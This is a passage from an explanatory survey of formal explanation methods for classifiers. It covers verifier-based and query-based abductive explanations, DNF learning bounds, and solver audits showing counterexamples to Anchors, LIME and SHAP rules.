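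They also tested a seven-layer network with about 230,000 ReLU units. With ε at 16/255, ordinary explanations on CIFAR-10 took just over seven hours per image, averaged over three images, and kept 731 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples. Every pixel was kept because its check timed out after 60 seconds, so the explanations are sufficient but may contain many unnecessary pixels.

De Palma and colleagues therefore propose "verifier-optimal" explanations, which divide the pixels into three groups:

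- **Invariants** can all vary together without changing the class, and the verifier has proved it.
- **Counterfactuals** are pixels for which the verifier has found a counterexample.
- **Unknowns** are pixels for which the verifier reached its time limit.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. The main change is that unknown pixels remain free during later checks instead of staying fixed. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and many checks end early. On the same CIFAR-10 images, the time fell to 1.8 hours. The explanations had 733 pixels, of which 467 were counterfactuals and 266 unknowns.

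A counterfactual pixel may change the class only in combination with unknown pixels, so it may be unnecessary while the unknown pixels stay fixed. However, if an explanation contains only counterfactual pixels, none of them can be dropped. If these pixels are sufficient by themselves, they form a true AXp within the radius, but the verifier can't determine whether they are sufficient.

The seven-layer network is also easier to verify than an ordinary network of its size, because its developers trained it to be provably robust to small changes.

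### FAME and the first results for a ResNet

*FAME* frees large groups of pixels without testing them in a fixed order. It uses bound propagation to calculate how much each free pixel could, at worst, reduce the predicted class's lead over each competing class. The pixels can vary together as long as their combined reduction stays within the lead over each class.

One example in the paper has two competing classes, with leads of 10 and 20 to overcome. Three pixels could contribute at most these amounts:

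| Pixel | Towards class 1 (limit 10) | Towards class 2 (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 3 |

Each pixel fits within both limits by itself. *FAME* starts with the third pixel because it uses the smallest share of either limit, at most 30%. Adding the first brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding the second as well would bring the total for class 1 to 12, so that pixel has to stay fixed for now.

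The bounds are very loose if all the pixels can vary at once. *FAME* therefore assumes that only a limited number can change, frees a group of that size or smaller, recalculates the bounds, and repeats.

On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, with ε at 0.01, *FAME* took 7.4 seconds and kept 322 features on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for VeriX+. *FAME* kept fewer features even though its explanations were not guaranteed to be minimal and those from VeriX+ were. This is possible because a minimal explanation, from which no feature can be removed, is not necessarily the smallest one. On a fully connected network for the same task, *FAME* was again faster but kept more features, 333 compared with 313.

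*FAME* also includes what its authors believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a network with connections that skip layers. The network had two residual blocks and classified CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels, with ε set to 2/255. VeriX+ with an exact solver consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round of *FAME* freed fewer than six pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes.

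The paper reports a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a final stage to free more. That stage can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages probably come from different images or settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The average explanation kept about 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on which figure is used.

The table compares the main image results. The times are only a rough guide because the researchers used different computers and radii.

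| Method | Model and images | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Ignatiev and colleagues | 15 or 20 hidden units, two MNIST digits | any | about 500 of 784 | 53 seconds |
| FaVeX, ordinary definition | 230,000 ReLU units, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| FaVeX, with unknowns | same | 16/255 | 733 | 1.8 hours |
| *FAME*, repeated rounds | ResNet with two blocks, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | about 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |

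The newer methods handle far larger networks than the 2018 one, but their explanations still contain hundreds of pixels and hold only for small changes. De Palma and colleagues note that even their largest networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

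## What can be guaranteed when the model can only be queried?

The solver-based methods need the model's weights or some other full description. Query access alone isn't enough to prove a rule unless the analyst already knows something about the model.

### Proof and sampling

Without assumptions about the model, verifying that an explanation has no exceptions can take exponentially many queries (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021, *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*). For example, if a model has 50 yes/no features and a rule fixes five of them, the rule covers 2^45 inputs, about 35 trillion. Checking them all at a million queries per second would take more than a year. If the analyst skips even one input, the answers fit both a model that follows the rule everywhere and one that breaks it on that input.

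Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the analyst draws 3,000 random inputs that fit the rule, and the model gives them all the class the rule predicts. If the rule failed on 0.1% of the inputs it covers, this would happen with probability 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general, it takes about ln(1/δ)/ε agreeing samples to support an error rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ, so no finite number of samples brings this bound to zero. An error rate just under 0.1% still allows about 35 billion exceptions. The estimate also holds only for the distribution the analyst sampled from.

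### Almost-sufficient sets

Blanc, Lange and Tan look for a small set of features such that, if those features keep their values and the others vary at random, the class changes with at most a small probability ε.

Such sets can be much shorter than exact ones. Suppose a bank asks whether applicants have a steady income and 19 other advantages. It refuses everyone without a steady income and approves everyone else except people who lack exactly one of the other 19. An applicant with all 20 advantages would be refused if any one of them were missing, so the only abductive explanation (AXp) for the approval contains all 20 features. But steady income alone is almost sufficient, because the bank refuses only 19 of the 524,288 possible applicants who have it.

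The algorithm relies on the fact that an input's path through a decision tree is a set of features. A tree that imitates a complex model well may be too large to build, since a tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves. But explaining one input requires only its own path, which has at most 30 tests. The algorithm works out this path without building the rest of the tree:

1. Use queries to estimate which feature, once fixed, makes the class least sensitive to random changes in the others.
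2. Fix that feature at its value in the input.
3. Repeat with the remaining features until the path reaches a leaf.
4. Sample inputs that share the fixed values to check that the error is at most ε. If the check fails, return no explanation.

The algorithm succeeds on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The size of its explanations depends on ε, δ and the average size of the model's smallest AXps, but not on the number of features. The number of queries is polynomial in these quantities and the number of features. The algorithm works for any model with yes/no features, but the guarantee holds when every combination of features is equally likely. For an error of at most 10% on 90% of inputs (ε = δ = 0.1), the proof uses a tree that disagrees with the model on at most 0.5% of the feature space.

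### Monotone models

If the analyst knows that a model is monotone, a single query can prove a rule, so the deletion algorithm can replace each solver call with one query. This classic algorithm by Dana Angluin needs at most n queries for n features.

The result never has more than k features, where k is the model's certificate complexity. If an applicant has only the advantages in the explanation, losing any of them would reverse the approval, so every explanation for this applicant must include them all. Some explanation for this applicant has at most k features, so the result does too. This argument fails for other models. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) cites functions for which every decision has an explanation of roughly log n features, but some AXp has a size proportional to n.

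Angluin's algorithm queries only inputs that differ from an earlier query by one feature. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, prove that any method with this restriction needs a number of queries proportional to n. They give a different algorithm for monotone models that needs only O(k⁸ log n) queries.

The algorithm starts with an empty set and adds one feature at a time. To choose each feature, it assumes that each advantage is present with probability p and finds the p at which approval and refusal are equally likely. It then fixes the feature with the most influence on the decision at that p, and stops when the remaining features no longer matter. This gives a small sufficient set for some input, but not necessarily for the applicant in question. Repeating this whole procedure about k times is enough to build a set for that applicant, because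 every sufficient set for approval shares a feature with every sufficient set for refusal. Angluin's algorithm then trims the result to at most k features.

The factor k⁸, which is 6,561 for k = 3, limits the practical benefit. If the constant in the bound were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the new algorithm would need fewer queries than Angluin's only on models with more than about 110,000 features. Gupta and Manoj later reduced the number of queries to the theoretical minimum. They also proved that finding a smallest explanation for a particular input of a monotone model takes n^Ω(k) queries, where k is now the size of that explanation.

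### Models that aren't monotone

Without monotonicity, a model might reject only inputs with one particular combination of k feature values. A random input has that combination with probability 1 in 2^k, which is about one in a million for k = 20, so the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2^k.

The same lower bound holds for monotone models if the analyst gets random examples instead of choosing queries. If a model approves only applicants with 20 particular advantages, nearly all random examples are refusals. With queries, the analyst can start from an applicant who has every advantage and remove the advantages one by one.

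Blanc and colleagues also prove that O(2^k k log n) queries are enough for any model whose certificate complexity is at most k. For small k, this makes exact explanations feasible with high probability, because exceptions to a rule can't be rare in such a model. Suppose every decision has a sufficient set of at most three features, and a rule has an exception. Three or fewer of the exception's feature values guarantee its class, so every input that fits the rule and shares those values is also an exception. These inputs make up at least one eighth of those the rule covers, so 23 random samples from the covered inputs will include an exception with a probability of over 95%.

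Queries can't prove that a model meets this condition, since a single strange input can violate it, but they can provide some evidence about the model's structure. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) covers tests of whether an unknown function has a DNF with at most s terms. Such a test distinguishes these functions from ones that are far from every DNF of that size, so a model with a few exceptions can still pass.

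### Certification when the model is known

In *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of query, where the model is fully known and each query reads one feature of an unknown input. For example, a clerk might know the loan formula and the details of an approved reference applicant, but not have opened a new applicant's file. The clerk must accept the new applicant if their details are identical to the reference applicant's, and reject them if the formula would refuse them. Otherwise, either answer is allowed.

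Kayal and colleagues prove that the number of features the clerk has to read in the worst case is exactly the certificate complexity, which is 2 for the loan model. Choosing the features at random doesn't reduce this number if the clerk must never make a mistake. The result gives certificate complexity a practical meaning, but it doesn't help an analyst who doesn't know the formula.

### Exact learning with two kinds of query

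To explain a whole model, the analyst has to learn a formula for it. Angluin's exact learning framework allows two kinds of query. A membership query returns the class of one input, which is what query access provides. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed formula matches the model on every input and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

Monotone DNFs are easy to learn with both. For the loan model, the process could go like this:

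1. The learner proposes "refuse everyone" and gets the approved applicant (1,1,1,0) as a counterexample.
2. Membership queries show that this applicant needs steady income and low debt but not the guarantor. The learner now has the term "a and b".
3. The learner proposes "a and b" and gets the counterexample (0,1,1,1), which membership queries reduce to "c and d".
4. The learner proposes "(a and b) or (c and d)", and there is no counterexample.

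This takes three equivalence queries and six membership queries. Each counterexample yields a new prime implicant, so a monotone model with s terms and n features takes s + 1 equivalence queries and at most sn membership queries. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists other formulas that learners can identify in polynomial time with both kinds of query, including DNFs in which each feature occurs at most twice and decision trees with a moderate number of leaves.

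Membership queries alone are not enough, even for monotone models. Suppose a bank has 20 separate routes to approval with two conditions each, and possibly one extra route that requires one condition from each pair. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible extra routes, and each affects only the applicant who meets exactly its 20 conditions, so in the worst case the analyst has to try all of these applicants. *Modal Fragments* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem that some restricted logical languages are exactly learnable with one more membership query than there are features, while all the others need more than polynomially many. The original theorem relied on cryptographic assumptions for the lower bound, but *Modal Fragments* points out that they are unnecessary.

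Nobody can answer an equivalence query for a real black box, because that would mean comparing the formula with the model on every input. Learners usually test a random batch of inputs instead. If the formula and the model disagree on an input, it serves as the counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the learner stops. The result is only "probably approximately correct", meaning that it is likely to have a low error rate on inputs from the sampled distribution. In the example with 20 routes, the batch would almost certainly miss the extra route, which affects one applicant in 2^40.

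Repeated tests also need larger batches, since each test gives a bad formula another chance to pass. A single test for an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples, but ten tests with the same overall confidence take about 5,300 samples each.

### How long it takes to learn a DNF

General DNFs are much harder to learn than monotone ones. The running times below are for an unknown DNF with s terms and n features, and Õ omits logarithmic factors.

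| Algorithm | Queries used | Running time | Terms for which this is polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant, 1984 | equivalence | O(n^s) | a constant number |
| Blum and Rudich, 1992 | both | polynomial in n and 2^s | about log n |
| Alman and colleagues, 2025 | both | polynomial in n, times 2^Õ(√s) | about (log n)² |

Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025) describe their algorithm in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* as the first improvement on this problem since Blum and Rudich. For n = 50 features and s = 10 terms, n^s is about 10^17 and 2^s is 1,024, though the later algorithms multiply 2^s by a polynomial in n.

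These algorithms don't necessarily return a DNF. Valiant's uses the fact that a DNF with s terms is equivalent to an "and" of clauses, each of which joins at most s literals with "or". The loan formula, for instance, becomes

(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d).

The learner starts with every possible clause of this length and deletes those that an approved applicant violates. The result still provides short explanations, because any refused applicant violates some clause, and the negation of that clause, such as "neither steady income nor a guarantor", guarantees refusal. The task is harder if the output must be a DNF with s terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the theorem that for s of 3 or more, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this from random examples unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence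 Query Learning of DNF* (2011) describes Angluin's related result that a learner needs more than polynomially many equivalence queries if it uses no other kind of query and proposes only DNFs.

The 2025 algorithm's output is even further from a readable rule, because it is a weighted sum with a threshold. The algorithm uses membership queries to find partial terms, combines them with a few other features, and learns a weight for each combination. The final formula matches the model on every input.

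Another approach uses membership queries and random examples from an unknown distribution instead of equivalence queries. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that produces a list of candidates for a single term of the DNF in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

How easily a learner can recover a monotone DNF depends greatly on whether it sees individual answers. *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (November 2026) proves a lower bound on what learners need if they see only approximate averages, such as how often approval and steady income occur together. The bound holds even when every input is equally likely and the number of terms grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The same formulas are easy to learn with membership and equivalence queries.

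### Horn rules from language models

In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) applied exact learning to real neural networks. They looked for Horn rules, which have the form "if certain features hold, then one other feature holds" or "certain features never hold together".

Most models don't correspond exactly to a set of Horn rules, so the target was the "Horn envelope", the strongest set of Horn rules that every positive input satisfies. How informative the envelope is can depend on which class counts as positive. In the loan example, no informative Horn rule holds for all approved applicants, so the envelope is empty. Two rules describe the refused applicants exactly: none has both steady income and low debt, and none has both a guarantor and collateral.

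Angluin's original algorithm for Horn rules may never stop if the model isn't Horn. Blum and colleagues changed it so that it always stops, although it can take exponential time. They also proved that learning Horn envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning arbitrary formulas made of clauses.

They tested four language models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Each query was a sentence that gave a person's period of birth, continent and occupation but left out the pronoun. The language model filled in either "he" or "she", and the program compared the result with the gender in the input. The features represented five periods, nine continents, ten occupations and two genders. They replaced equivalence queries with random batches, up to a limit of 50, 100 or 200, and ran each experiment ten times.

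With the limit at 200 batches, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. According to these rules, no priest, mathematician, footballer or banker is female, and no nurse is male. The base models associated only nursing with women, although the list included other occupations that people stereotype as female, such as dancer. A run took about 12 to 16 hours with 200 batches and about 1 to 2 hours with 50.

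These results matched the biases that Blum and colleagues found by simpler probing, but the experiment didn't need a learning algorithm. Even if each attribute can also be unknown, there are only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 sentences, and querying all of them would have established exactly which rules held for them. A learning algorithm is more useful when there are too many inputs to list, but then random batches can miss exceptions.

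### Explainers that see only a dataset

Some analysts can't choose their queries and have only a record of past decisions. They can look for a set of feature values that doesn't appear together in any record with a different class. Amgoud and colleagues point out that checking such a set takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of features, however complex the model is. But the explanation is guaranteed only for the recorded inputs.

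Earlier work had already shown that no such explainer can have all three of the following properties, assuming that an explanation contains only facts about the input it explains:

- **Success:** every recorded decision has at least one explanation.
- **Irreducibility:** no explanation contains a feature that the records show to be unnecessary.
- **Coherence:** explanations for different classes can't both apply to the same input.

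Four decisions by the loan model are enough to show the conflict:

| Applicant (a,b,c,d) | Decision |
|---|---|
| (1,1,0,1) | approve |
| (0,1,0,1) | refuse |
| (0,1,1,1) | approve |
| (0,1,1,0) | refuse |

The first two applicants differ only in income, so any explanation of the first approval must include steady income. No refused applicant in the table has steady income, so steady income alone is enough to explain the approval. Similarly, the only irreducible explanation of the last refusal is "no collateral". But both explanations would apply to a new applicant with steady income and no collateral, even though they imply opposite decisions. An analyst would need query access, not just these records, to see how the model classifies such an applicant.

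Amgoud and colleagues generalise this result and identify other conflicts. For example, Coherence also conflicts with Completeness, which requires an explainer to return every explanation that fits the records. Irreducibility causes problems when the dataset grows, because a new record can refute an old explanation or show that a feature is necessary after all.

Amgoud and colleagues propose giving up Irreducibility, which means accepting some unnecessary features in explanations. They introduce the first dataset-based explainers that satisfy both Success and Coherence. One of their methods keeps only explanations that don't conflict with any other explanation the data allow. They tried it on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, assuming a classifier that labels every animal correctly. "Gives milk" is enough to separate the antelope from every non-mammal in the data, and "has feathers"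 separates the crow from every non-bird. These explanations conflict because the feature space includes animals with both properties. The conflict-free explanation they report for the antelope has 14 features.

Their other method fits a decision tree to the records and explains the tree's decisions over the whole feature space. For the zoo data, the explanations are "gives milk" for the antelope and "no milk and has feathers" for the crow. These explanations are short and don't conflict, but outside the dataset they are guaranteed to hold only for the tree. A tree for the four loan decisions could approve everyone with steady income and test for a guarantor and collateral otherwise. This tree matches all four records, and "steady income" is a correct AXp of its first decision, but the bank's actual model refuses an applicant who has steady income and nothing else.

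## How reliable are local rule methods such as Anchors?

Anchors and LORE explain a single decision by querying the model on many inputs and deriving a rule from its outputs. They don't need the model's weights, but they can't prove that their rules hold everywhere. Researchers with full access to a model can check such rules with a solver, and in one large audit they found counterexamples to most of Anchors' rules on four of five datasets. How serious this is depends on how often the counterexamples occur and whether they are realistic.

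### How Anchors works

The idea comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, who looked for a rule that "anchors" a decision, so that changes to the other features almost never matter. The full method followed from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. It samples variations of the input and measures two properties of a rule A:

- **Precision** is the share of sampled inputs satisfying A that get the same class as the original input.
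- **Coverage** is the share of all sampled inputs that satisfy A.

For data in tables, Anchors keeps the feature values named in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a validation dataset. The user chooses a precision threshold τ, typically 0.95, and a permitted probability of error δ. Anchors then looks for the rule with the widest coverage that satisfies

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

There are exponentially many possible rules, so Anchors builds them one condition at a time. Take the approved loan applicant (1,1,0,0), who has steady income and low debt but no guarantor or collateral, and suppose that all 16 combinations of features are equally likely:

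1. The candidate conditions are the four facts about this applicant. "Steady income" and "low debt" each have a precision of 5/8, while "no guarantor" and "no collateral" each have 2/8.
2. Anchors keeps one of the best, say "steady income", and tries adding each of the others. "Low debt" raises the precision to 1, and either of the others lowers it to 1/2.
3. "Steady income and low debt" is above the threshold, so the search ends. The rule covers 4 of the 16 inputs.

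In this case the rule is also an abductive explanation (AXp). In practice Anchors has to estimate the precisions from queries. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem and uses most of its queries on the candidates that might still be the best. It keeps sampling the leading candidate and its closest rival until their confidence intervals overlap by no more than a small tolerance. It then samples the winner until its interval lies wholly above or below τ.

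Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the default Anchors software for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation. If several rules qualify, as often happens with easy predictions, it picks one at random. They also prove that, for linear text classifiers, a simplified version of Anchors selects only words that favour the predicted class, starting with the most influential.

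The guarantee depends on the inputs that Anchors samples. Suppose 97% of the applicants in the bank's validation data have low debt. "Steady income" alone then has a precision of at least 97%, and Anchors can return it as the whole explanation. This rule meets the definition even though the refused applicant (1,0,1,0) fits it.

### How LORE works

Guidotti and colleagues introduced LORE in 2018. It generates synthetic neighbours of the input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines inputs and keeps the most useful ones. The model puts some of these neighbours in the same class as the input and others in different classes. LORE then trains a small decision tree on the model's outputs for these neighbours. The path that the input follows through the tree becomes the rule, and the paths to another class that require the fewest changes to the input become "counterfactual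 rules".

Applicants who differ from (1,1,0,0) in one feature are refused the loan if they lack steady income or low debt, and approved otherwise. A decision tree trained on these neighbours would give the rule "if steady income and low debt, then approve" and the counterfactual rule "if no steady income, then refuse". The approval rule holds for every applicant, but the counterfactual rule fails for those without steady income who have a guarantor and collateral.

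LORE's rules exactly describe the tree, but the tree only approximates the model near the input. Unlike Anchors, LORE doesn't require a rule to meet a precision threshold. The solver audits below tested Anchors and two methods that score features, LIME and SHAP, but not LORE.

### The 2019 solver audit

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked explanations of XGBoost models. XGBoost trains many small decision trees, each of which adds to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Each model had 50 trees per class, with a depth of 3. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote the trees as constraints and used a solver to search the whole feature space for a counterexample to each explanation.

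They did this for every distinct input in five datasets. The adult dataset is about whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, lending is about bad loans, and german is about credit risk. Recidivism and compas are about whether people reoffend.

| Dataset | Inputs | Anchors: counterexample exists | Anchors: AXp | LIME: counterexample exists | LIME: AXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 30.8% |
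| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 1.3% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 7.5% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 0.1% |

The remaining explanations were weak AXps. Across all five datasets, about 64% of Anchors' rules had a counterexample.

LIME fits a linear model around the input and gives each feature a weight, so it doesn't produce a rule by itself. The user also has to set how many features it reports, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of an AXp they had already computed. Because this helped LIME, it's hard to tell from the table which method is more reliable.

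The lending results are much better than the others, probably because the lending model's decisions are simpler. Its AXps had only 1.4 features on average, so a short rule was often enough. On german, AXps averaged 9.0 features, while Anchors' rules had 2.2.

### A toad that fits the rule for a reptile

One example in the audit uses a much smaller model, with a single tree for each of seven animal classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

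The model is small enough to check by hand. Each tree tests one feature: tail, feathers, six legs, fins, backbone, milk or venom. The toad has no tail, so "amphibian" scores 0.0079, and no venom, so "reptile" scores −0.0445. The other five classes all score below −0.05.

The rule also leaves out feathers, which affect the model's decision. In the trees, any animal with feathers that fits the rule scores 0.2853 for "bird", higher than for any other class, so ordinary birds are counterexamples too. The model never tests for hair or teeth, so half of the rule's conditions have no effect on its decisions.

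Using Anchors to look for bias calls for caution. Ribeiro and colleagues judged a recidivism model unfair for bail decisions because race and gender featured prominently in its anchors. They may have been right, but a feature's presence in an anchor doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired rules that had counterexamples. They used the deletion algorithm but released the features outside the rule first, to keep as much of the original rule as possible. For the pit viper, this gave "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". These six conditions guarantee "reptile" even without venom, because they keep every other class's score below −0.05. On the recidivism dataset, repairing rules and removing unnecessary features increased the average rule length from 3.3 features to 6.0.

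### Does a counterexample refute an anchor?

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defends the audit by quoting the original description of an anchor, in which changes to the other features "do not matter". By that description, an anchor should pass the test for a sufficient set of features. But in the description's next sentence the prediction is "(almost) always the same", and the formal definition allows exceptions. With the precision threshold τ at 0.95, up to 5% of the sampled inputs that fit a rule may get a different class.

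The audit counted the rules that had at least one exception, so a rule that fails on one input in a billion counts the same as one that fails half the time. The figure of 99.7% means that a reader who takes these rules as guarantees will almost always be mistaken, but the rules could still be right for most inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the 2016 version of Anchors on held-out records from real datasets, which is closer to the method's own definition. For any given coverage, the rules were more precise than LIME's linear explanations. Two short rules were enough to describe a model's behaviour on 65% of the adult data with high precision. The audit's 80.5% result on adult is for a different model, but the two findings are compatible because a rule can be right for nearly all real people and still have a counterexample in the feature space.

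Another objection is that many counterexamples could never occur. A solver that treats every combination of values as possible may refute a rule by using an input that describes an unmarried husband. Anchors has a milder form of this problem. When it copies most of a row from one person and fills in the rest from another, it can also create an unmarried husband, so some of the inputs it uses to estimate precision are impossible.

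### Audits with background knowledge

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested this objection by restricting the solver to counterexamples that satisfied every rule in a set, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". They extracted these rules about the features from each dataset and kept only those with no exceptions in the training data, which left about 2,000 per dataset. On held-out data, the rules were about 99% accurate on average.

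The experiment covered 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model: ordered rule lists, boosted trees like those in the 2019 audit, and binarized neural networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1. It also included SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. For LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues used all the features whose weights supported the decision as the explanation. The table gives the average share of correct explanations, first without and then with background knowledge.

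| Method | Rule lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24.0% → 73.9% | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% |
| LIME | 6.1% → 31.1% | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5% → 91.7% | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% |

The objection is therefore largely right about Anchors, because most of Anchors' incorrect rules had only counterexamples that the background knowledge excludes. But more than a quarter had at least one counterexample that looks possible.

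SHAP's high scores need careful interpretation because a longer list of features is more likely to be sufficient. Yu and colleagues found that most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much larger than necessary.

The background knowledge is also imperfect. A realistic new person might break just one of the 2,000 rules, and the solver would then exclude that person as impossible. This would make the explanations look more reliable than they are. The rules may also fail to rule out some impossible inputs, which would make the explanations look less reliable than they are.

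Constraints also make exact explanations shorter. For boosted trees on the adult dataset, the smallest AXps shrank from 5.0 features to 2.8 on average, so anchors lose part of their apparent advantage in length when both methods can ignore impossible inputs.

Exact explanations were also faster to compute. They took about 0.08 seconds each for boosted trees, compared with 0.35 for Anchors, and about 0.2 seconds for binarized networks, compared with about 11 for Anchors. An analyst who can run the audit therefore has little reason to use Anchors. Anchors is most useful for models that are too large for a solver or that allow only queries, but nobody can run the audit on those models.

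### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how often a rule fails, which a solver can't show by finding one counterexample. They used a model counter, a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula, to count all the inputs that fit an anchor and those that also got the predicted class. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule's precision without relying on Anchors' samples.

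They applied this to binarized networks with about 25 units per layer, trained on the adult, lending and recidivism datasets. The counter they used is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% probability, but in practice its errors are closer to 4%. They counted over the whole feature space and also over a neighbourhood of the input, since Anchors is presented as a local method.

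Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors is fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. Marques-Silva describes the measured chance of a wrong prediction as significant. So the number of exceptions is not always negligible, and the argument that Anchors offers high precision instead of certainty doesn't fully answer the criticism.

However, a count gives every allowed input the same weight, while Anchors samples from real rows. In the bank where 97% of applicants have low debt, "steady income" has a precision of at least 97% on Anchors' samples but 62.5% in a count of all combinations. Both figures are correct, but a user who wants to know how the rule will perform on future applicants needs a sample of those applicants.

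### Rules from a constraint solver

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) replaces Anchors' step-by-step search with an optimal one. The method queries the model on a random sample of inputs, then considers every rule that uses at most k of the feature values of the input being explained. Each rule predicts that input's class where it applies and the other class everywhere else. A solver finds the rule whose predictions differ from the model's on the fewest sampled inputs. The solver uses only the sampled inputs and the model's outputs on them, so it doesn't need the model's weights.

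The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error of the explanation is at most ε above the disagreement rate of the best possible rule. For d yes/no features, this takes

(2/ε²) × (k ln d + ln(2/δ))

samples. With 60 features, rules of up to five conditions and 95% confidence, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 4,800 samples. With 1,000 samples, the number used in the main experiment, the margin is about 22 points.

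The guarantee holds only on average over the inputs to be explained. Koriche and colleagues warn that the error can be much larger among the inputs a particular rule covers. Suppose a model approves 1% of all inputs, spread evenly. A five-condition rule for approval covers 1/32 of the feature space. If we approve those inputs and refuse all others, we disagree with the model on only about 4% of all inputs, but the rule is wrong for 99% of the inputs it covers.

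They compared their method with Anchors on neural networks trained on 25 datasets, limiting their own rules to five conditions each. Their method's average error was lower than Anchors' on all 25 datasets and below 20% on 20 of them. On the adult census data, for example, its error was 19% and Anchors' was 44%; on compas, the errors were 9% and 59%. Their method often used its full limit of 60 seconds per explanation, while Anchors took less than one second. A faster version that ignores some of the samples usually had slightly higher errors, and on one dataset it did worse than Anchors.

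These results probably exaggerate the difference. Anchors sometimes returned a rule that predicted a different class from the one the model gave the input, which the method's definition rules out. Its error on one credit dataset was 97%. These failures may come from the way the experiment ran Anchors. The test inputs were also random combinations of yes/no features. If each original feature was split into three intervals, with a yes/no feature for each, only three of the eight combinations are possible, because a value falls in exactly one interval. With ten original features split this way, about one random input in 18,000 would be possible. The comparison therefore shows which rules fit the models better on mostly artificial inputs, but it doesn't show which rules would be more reliable for real people.

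### Faster versions of Anchors

Anchors can need thousands of queries for one explanation, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces this computation by storing and reusing the short, general rules that Anchors produces partway through its search. When a similar input arrives, it replaces each condition in a stored rule with the closest matching feature of the new input, then adds conditions until the rule reaches the usual precision threshold.

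The largest gain was for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The average time per explanation fell from 513 seconds to 59, with 87% fewer samples. For seven other combinations of model and task, including image classification, the method was 1.7 to 4.6 times as fast as Anchors.

The rules for Llama 3 had nearly the same precision as before, but their average length rose from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. *MAnchors* attributes this to stored rules that don't quite suit the new input, so the method has to add conditions to compensate. An earlier method by Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024) explains whole datasets faster by lowering the precision requirement and skipping some inputs.

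*MAnchors* speeds up sampling but uses the same definition of precision as Anchors, so it gives the same guarantee and its rules can have the same kinds of counterexamples. Its experiments set δ to 0.6, which under that definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the 95% threshold.

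## How do methods build rules for a whole model?

Anchors and LORE explain one decision at a time. To describe a whole model, a method needs rules that together cover every input. A program with the model's full description can convert the model into a diagram, tree or formula that gives the same class on every input. The result can be too large to read, so many methods instead learn a shorter rule set that agrees with the model most of the time.

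### Compiling a classifier into a diagram

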